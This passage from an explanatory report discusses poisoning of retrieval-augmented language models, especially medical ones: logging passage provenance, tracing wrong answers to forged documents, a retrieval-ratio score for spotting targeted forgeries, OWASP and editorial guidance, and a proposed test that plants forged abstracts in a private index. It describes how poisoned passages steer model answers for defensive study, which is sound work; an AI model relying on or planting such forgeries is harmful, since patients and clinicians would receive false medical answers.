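To trace a reported wrong answer to the passage behind it, the operator needs two kinds of records made in advance. One lists the passages the model received for each answer. The other lists each passage's source, its document version, who added it and when. With both, the operator can remove the false document, look for others from the same source and find the people who received answers based on it.

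The list of retrieved passages doesn't by itself show which passages caused a wrong answer. An operator could remove one passage at a time and ask the question again, but if all five are poisoned, the remaining four still support the same answer. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG make the cause easier to find because they already produce a separate answer from each passage. *ProGRank* notes that other researchers have built systems to trace attacks to poisoned texts so that operators can clean the corpus.

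All of this depends on someone noticing the error. Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to check passages by hand, since models also give wrong answers for many other reasons. Retrieval logs can give a warning before anyone complains. Thornton divides the number of times a document is retrieved for sensitive questions by its total number of retrievals. A score near 1 means the document is retrieved almost only for those questions, as a targeted forgery would be. In a medical index, though, a genuine abstract about one rare disease could have the same score.

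### Guidance and measured performance

Operators have more guidance on these controls than evidence that they work. According to Thornton, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes weaknesses in vectors and embeddings among its ten main risks for language-model applications in 2025. Their inclusion is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show which control works.

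Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, recommend different standards for different levels of risk. For guideline retrieval, which they consider medium risk, they recommend local testing, clear attribution to sources and rules for passing uncertain answers to a person. Retrieval from approved sources may help, they write, but hospitals must check that it finds the right material, that the sources are current and that the citations support the answer. They also want studies of clinical systems to state the model version, the date of access and the retrieval sources, though they acknowledge that vendors often don't disclose the exact version.

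Their article is an editorial, so these are proposals rather than test results. Cureus published it five months after retracting its paper on bixonimania.

A product's promise to search only trusted journals describes what it can retrieve, not how its answers change when one of those journals publishes a forgery. A vendor could measure that change by adding forged abstracts to a private copy of the index and comparing the answers with each control switched on and off. The test would need to cover rare diseases and new drugs. It would also need to include some genuine papers that overturn older advice, to count how many of them the controls suppress.
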